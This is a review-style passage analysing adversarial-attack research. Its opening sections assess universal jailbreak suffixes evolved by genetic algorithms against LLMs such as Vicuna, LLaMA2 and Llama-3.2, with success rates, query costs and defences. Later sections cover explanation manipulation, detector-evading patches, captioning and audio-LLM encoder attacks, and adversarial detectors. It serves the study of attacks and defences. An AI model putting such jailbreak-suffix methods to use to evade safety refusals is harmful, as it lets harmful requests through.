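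The column for plain requests also shows the effect of repetition. Without an attack, Vicuna's rate was 58% within five attempts, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. Nguyen and colleagues sent LLaMA2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. For half of the requests, at least one reply passed the StrongREJECT criteria, though an informal reading by one of the researchers put the share at about 42%. This took 5,000 queries, while the smallest Open Sesame search used 50,000. An attacker repeating plain requests would still have to find the useful reply among 100, and a finished suffix can be reused on new requests. But a fair test of a 50,000-query search would compare it with the same number of plain requests.

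The claim to have been first to combine these properties is plausible if "universal" means that the same suffix works across requests. "Automated" describes only the suffix, though, because Lapid and his co-authors wrote the accompanying instruction by hand. Other groups working on similar problems released AutoDAN and PAIR in October 2023, the month after Open Sesame.

### Later attacks and defences

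Later methods differ in the access they need. AutoDAN and similar searches for fluent prompts use the target's token probabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that they work much better on Vicuna than on LLaMA2. Attacks in which another model rewrites the request need only the target's replies. *REPRO* (2026) describes an evolutionary method of this general kind and reports a 100% success rate on 50 requests for every model tested, though it notes that several other methods come close. Adaptive random search, like AutoDAN, uses token probabilities. In Luo and Han's tests, prompts made this way transferred to Claude Sonnet 4 on 44% of requests, but to LLaMA2 on only 2%.

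Luo and Han also tested 15 defences, including filters that check the incoming prompt or the finished reply. No single defence was best against everything, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness on ordinary requests. They found the defences also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their attack comparison is less up to date, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer leading models and Luo and Han ran their targets with reasoning switched off. It is therefore weak evidence of how transferred suffixes would fare against the strongest systems of late 2026.

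### GAS-Leak-LLM, a close relative

There appears to be no published rerun of Open Sesame, and it is not among Luo and Han's 19 attacks or Nguyen and colleagues' eight. The closest test is in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, by Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (June 2026). They also evolved a universal suffix with a genetic algorithm, using only the model's replies and the same dataset of 520 requests. Their search ran for 100 generations of 10 candidates, with each candidate tested on 20 requests, for a total of 20,000 queries.

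Anifer and colleagues used a different scoring rule, which gave −1 to any reply containing a refusal phrase. For other replies, they used a trained network to measure how similar the reply was to the harmful answer expected for that request, then subtracted its similarity to a standard refusal. They counted a score of at least 0.6 as a jailbreak. The score depends on more than the first few words of a reply, but it measures resemblance, and nobody graded whether the answers were useful.

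On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 31 of the 520 requests (5.96%) succeeded without a suffix. Suffixes made of random-looking tokens, the kind that Open Sesame evolves, raised this to 11.96%. Readable suffixes raised it to 19.60%, the highest rate in any of their settings. A suffix evolved on the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 13.80% on Llama, so some of the effect carried over between model families.

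Every kind of suffix slightly lowered the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B, from 92.88% without a suffix to between 89% and 92%. A high success rate shows that a suffix works only if it exceeds the rate without one. Anifer and colleagues attributed the difference between Qwen and Llama to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and, often, to refuse harmful ones. They had used the tuned version of Llama but the untuned base version of Qwen, and the two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tuning.

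The Llama figures are far below Open Sesame's, but they don't refute it. Anifer and colleagues attacked newer and smaller models, used a different scoring rule and tested each candidate on 20 requests instead of 50. Their final test was easier in one respect, because it covered all 520 requests, including those used in the search. Like Open Sesame, their study didn't test suffixes of meaningless text as a control. It compared the evolved suffixes only with no suffix, so even the rise from 5.96% to 11.96% could come partly from adding any meaningless text.

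## Attacks on other image systems, and detectors for adversarial inputs

Before *Open Sesame!*, Lapid and his co-authors also attacked image systems that do more than label pictures. They changed the explanations that accompany a classifier's answers, hid people from software that detects them, and made a captioning program describe the wrong scene. The first two attacks use evolutionary algorithms and need only the target's outputs. The captioning attack uses gradients from a component that anyone can download.

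### Changing an explanation but not the answer

An explanation map has the same height and width as the input image and shows how strongly each pixel influenced a classifier's answer. The simplest method, called Gradient, measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A doctor might use such a map to check whether a classifier relied on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan.

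Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can replace the map with that of another image while the predicted class stays the same. Snir Vitrack Tamam and Lapid contributed equally to the work. Earlier researchers had done this with the model's gradients. The new algorithm, AttaXAI, needs only the classifier's scores and the explanation map for each query. It alters the image to minimize

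fitness = α × (distance between its map and the target map) + β × (distance between its scores and the original scores)

where α and β set the weight of each goal.

AttaXAI searches with an evolution strategy. Unlike the genetic algorithms in QuEry Attack and *Open Sesame!*, it does not breed candidates from pairs of parents. It keeps one current solution x, samples n random variations ε around it at a scale σ, and uses their fitness to estimate the slope:

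slope ≈ (1/nσ) × Σ fitness(x + σε) × ε

Suppose the solution is the single number 5, σ is 1, and the two variations are +1 and −1. The variations produce 6 and 4. If 6 has a fitness of 3 and 4 has a fitness of 7, the slope is ½ × (3 × 1 + 7 × (−1)) = −2. The fitness falls as the number rises, so the search moves towards higher numbers. The calculation is the same for an image, which contains thousands of numbers.

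Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on two classifiers for CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and two for ImageNet. They used 100 random pairs of images and allowed 50,000 queries per pair. The predicted class never changed. The table shows the average squared error between the altered image's map and the target map.

| Classifier and dataset | Map error after 10,000 queries | Map error after 50,000 queries |
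|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These errors look tiny, but their size depends on how the maps are scaled, and the paper's results table does not give the error before the attack. The main evidence is a set of sample images whose altered and target maps Tamam and colleagues describe as essentially identical. They also found that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing.

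The fitness function does not penalize changes to the image itself. In three of the four settings, the average squared difference from the original image more than tripled between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, from 0.010 to 0.033 or 0.034. The figure for the fourth setting is evidently a misprint. In many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries, so an attacker who wants an inconspicuous change would do better to stop early.

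Gradient was the easiest explanation method to manipulate. Tamam and colleagues concluded that Guided Backpropagation, a variant of Gradient that discards negative influences, was the most robust. That holds for VGG16 and MobileNet, but on Inception-v3 Guided Backpropagation was among the easiest to manipulate. AttaXAI works only on services that return both scores and explanation maps, not on those that show users only an answer. Tamam and colleagues argued that this requirement is realistic because many applications now include explanations.

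### A patch that hides people

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and reports how confident it is. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) evolved patches, which are pictures placed on a person's clothing to make detectors miss that person. Each patch is a quarter of the size of the box around the person. A patch attack limits which part of the image changes but not how much it changes, so the patch is usually easy to see. Lapid and colleagues wanted theirs to pass for an ordinary picture, such as a print on a shirt.

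They therefore searched over the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates a realistic picture from a short list of numbers, instead of over pixels. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each has 196,608 numbers, while BigGAN takes 128, about 1,500 times fewer. The paper's description of the experiments gives 120 numbers and patches of 128 by 128 pixels, which is still about 400 times fewer. The search could still produce abstract images, so they limited how large the input numbers could be and rewarded patches that were smooth and resembled a recognizable object.

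Like AttaXAI, the attack uses an evolution strategy. It mainly minimizes the product of the detector's confidence that a box contains an object and its confidence that the object is a person. The attacker needs to see these scores, which Lapid and colleagues list as a limitation.

They tested the patches on photographs from the INRIA person dataset and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or detects people who aren't there. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The table gives the best result for each kind of attack.

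| Detector | No attack | Best other black-box attack | Patch of Invisibility | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 47.1 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 82.2 | 57.3 | 85.9 |

The lead over other black-box attacks is large, and even the worst of the eight settings that Lapid and colleagues tried beat every one of them on all five detectors. Two of these rival attacks also serve as controls of a kind that the QuEry Attack and Open Sesame experiments lacked. On Tiny-YOLOv3, an evolution strategy working directly on pixels lowered the detector's score only to 77.7, and a random search over the generator's inputs lowered it to 68.2, compared with 23.2 for the full method. Both the generator and the evolution strategy seem to matter. But Lapid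 and colleagues report no result for an ordinary picture of the same size, so some of the drop may come from covering part of the person.

Lapid and colleagues' method beat only one of two white-box attacks on each of the detectors YOLOv5s and SSD-L, though they wrote that it beat both. It beat both on L-DETR, where the white-box attacks barely worked, perhaps because the researchers ran them with default settings.

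Patches also worked to some extent on detectors other than the one used to evolve them. The best patch for Tiny-YOLOv4 lowered YOLOv5s to 36.4, but L-DETR only to 80.2.

Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how natural nine patches looked, three from each of three methods. The team's own patches averaged 72.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 59.6 for a white-box method that also used an image generator and about 14 for one that did not. With only three patches per method, the lead over the other generator-based method is weak evidence that the team's patches look more natural, and that other method produced the highest-rated single patch.

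The researchers tested the patches only digitally, by inserting them into existing photographs, and left real-world settings to future work. They acknowledge that changes in lighting, movement and the limits of the material remain open problems for printed patches. On his website, however, Lapid lists the paper under a title that includes the word "Physical" and writes that the patches "physically fool" detectors.

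### Attacks through a public encoder

Captioning programs usually have an encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from the embedding. Many developers reuse a public encoder. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) showed that a gray-box attacker who has the encoder but not the decoder can change the caption.

The attacker computes the encoder's gradient and changes the image to minimize

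loss = cosine similarity(original embedding, altered embedding) + 0.1 × (distance between the two images)

subject to a bound on how much any pixel can change. The decoder then receives an embedding that no longer represents the picture. *Open Sesame!* later used the same similarity measure to score replies. For a targeted attack, Lapid and Sipper instead moved the embedding towards that of another image, so that the program would write a caption for that one. They sent no queries to the full captioning system while making the altered images.

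They tested the attack on ViT-GPT2, then the most-used captioning model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They used 1,000 photographs from the Flickr30k dataset, having first removed images that the model captioned badly. A separate network, CLIP, scored how well each caption matched its image.

| Bound on pixel change | Untargeted: before, after | Targeted: before, after |
|---|---|---|
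| 0.05 | 0.273, 0.166 | 0.261, 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314, 0.155 | 0.329, 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279, 0.182 | 0.301, 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364, 0.189 | 0.286, 0.134 |

The score fell in every row, so the attack works, but the rows are hard to compare. The scores before the attack shouldn't depend on the bound, because nobody has altered the images yet, but they range from 0.261 to 0.364. With 1,000 images per row and the reported spread, chance would explain differences of only about 0.001, so the rows must differ in their images or in some part of the procedure. Lapid and Sipper suggested that larger changes did not lower the score further because visible distortions made the model more cautious, but these figures can't be used to test that explanation.

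For the targeted attacks, a lower score shows only that the caption no longer fits the original image, not that it fits the chosen image. Lapid and Sipper reported that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they did not say how often. They also uploaded altered images to Hugging Face's hosted copy of ViT-GPT2 and got the same captions as on their own computer. This shows that the attack also works on a deployed copy of the model, but not that it transfers to a different captioning model.

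Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an open language model that accepts sound. For each of three spoken phrases, they computed a single faint noise that, when added to almost any recording, makes the encoder's output resemble its output for that phrase. They tested each noise on 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets. The average success rate was 72.8% for a phrase that wakes a voice assistant, 92.6% for a command to unlock a door and 91.5% for a threat to delete data. Random noise of the same maximum strength never worked.

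Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's transcription matched the phrase exactly, except that they allowed spelling variants of the wake phrase. This is a strict test of transcription, but it doesn't show that an assistant would carry out the command. They argued that the attack poses a wider risk because many systems share the same encoders, but they tested only one model.

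### Why detectors fail, and how RADAR trains them

One defence against such attacks leaves the original model unchanged and adds a second network that flags adversarial inputs. Lapid has worked on several of these adversarial detectors, which are unrelated to the object detectors above. The most thorough test is in Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*.

A detector trained on ordinary attacks learns to recognize images made to fool the classifier alone. But the detector is also a neural network, and an attacker who has a copy can compute its gradient too. The attacker then looks for a change δ, within the pixel bound, that maximizes

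classifier's error on (x + δ) + detector's error on (x + δ)

This sum can be hard to optimize, because a step that helps fool one network may undo progress on the other. Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two solutions in 2021, both based on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along a gradient and keeps the result within the bound. Selective PGD takes steps only against a network that the image has not yet fooled. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other network.

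Lapid and colleagues trained six detectors on each of three datasets: CIFAR10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Every detector scored 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but most scored 0.00 against orthogonal PGD, so they rated practically every attacked image as less suspicious than the clean ones.

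Their answer, RADAR, is adversarial training for the detector. For each batch of clean images, the algorithm

1. creates attacked versions that try to fool both the classifier and the current detector;
2. mixes them with the clean images and labels each image as clean or attacked;
3. updates the detector to tell them apart, without changing the classifier.

The next batch of attacks targets the updated detector, so the training examples adapt as it improves. The table shows the average results against orthogonal PGD with a bound of 16/255. An attack succeeds if it fools both networks when the detector's threshold is set to flag 5% of clean images.

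| Dataset | AUC before RADAR | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

The detectors did about as well against selective PGD, which Lapid and colleagues had not used in training. Most also kept an AUC of at least 0.99 when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training. Smaller changes to the images were harder to detect. With tighter bounds on those changes, the attack success rate rose to as much as 17% for some detectors on CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

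Lapid and colleagues wrote that RADAR avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks, because the classifier stays the same. But at the threshold used in the table, the system would wrongly reject one clean image in 20.

A more serious concern is that RADAR may have made the detectors' weaknesses harder to find with gradients without removing them. Before RADAR training, the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off at a much higher value, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But the loss could also level off because the detector's gradients had become less useful, and the main tests used only gradient-based attacks. An attack that needs no gradients, such as QuEry Attack with the detector's score added to its fitness, would help settle this.

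### Three other detectors

In *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect attacks on software that recognizes faked faces, using both the face and its explanation map. The best version averaged 87.5% accuracy, although it was trained on only one kind of attack. When attackers knew about the defence, the system caught fewer than 1% of attacked frames with one of the two deepfake detectors. With the other, it caught anywhere from almost none to over 98%, depending on the attack.

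Pinhasov and colleagues called this attacker unrealistic, because someone uploading a video would not know which checks a platform runs. *Fortify the Guardian*, which Lapid also co-wrote in 2024, by contrast criticizes evaluations that assume an attacker knows nothing about the detector. *Foiling Explanations* had already warned that defences based on explanation maps may be unreliable because the maps can be manipulated.

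Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, used no attack examples in training. They attached small networks to a classifier's inner layers and trained them on clean images to group each class tightly, so that an adversarial image would stand out from the groups. Combined with an existing detector, the method had average F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms, of between 79.7% and 95.1% against four standard attacks at a bound of 8/255. They chose the best threshold separately for each test, which makes these figures optimistic, and did not test the method against an attacker who knew the defence.

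*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) detects patches using a database of known examples, including some from *Patch of Invisibility*. The system retrieves the entries most similar to parts of a new image and gives them to a model that handles both pictures and text, which decides whether the image contains a patch. With four examples and Google's Gemini 2.0, it correctly classified 91% to 99% of a balanced set of clean and digitally patched images. It also detected patches in 94% to 98% of the images in APRICOT, a collection of photographs of real printed patches. Every APRICOT image contains a patch, so that result doesn't measure false alarms. The main experiments don't test an attacker who knows the defence and designs a patch to look unlike anything in the database. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on having a representative collection.
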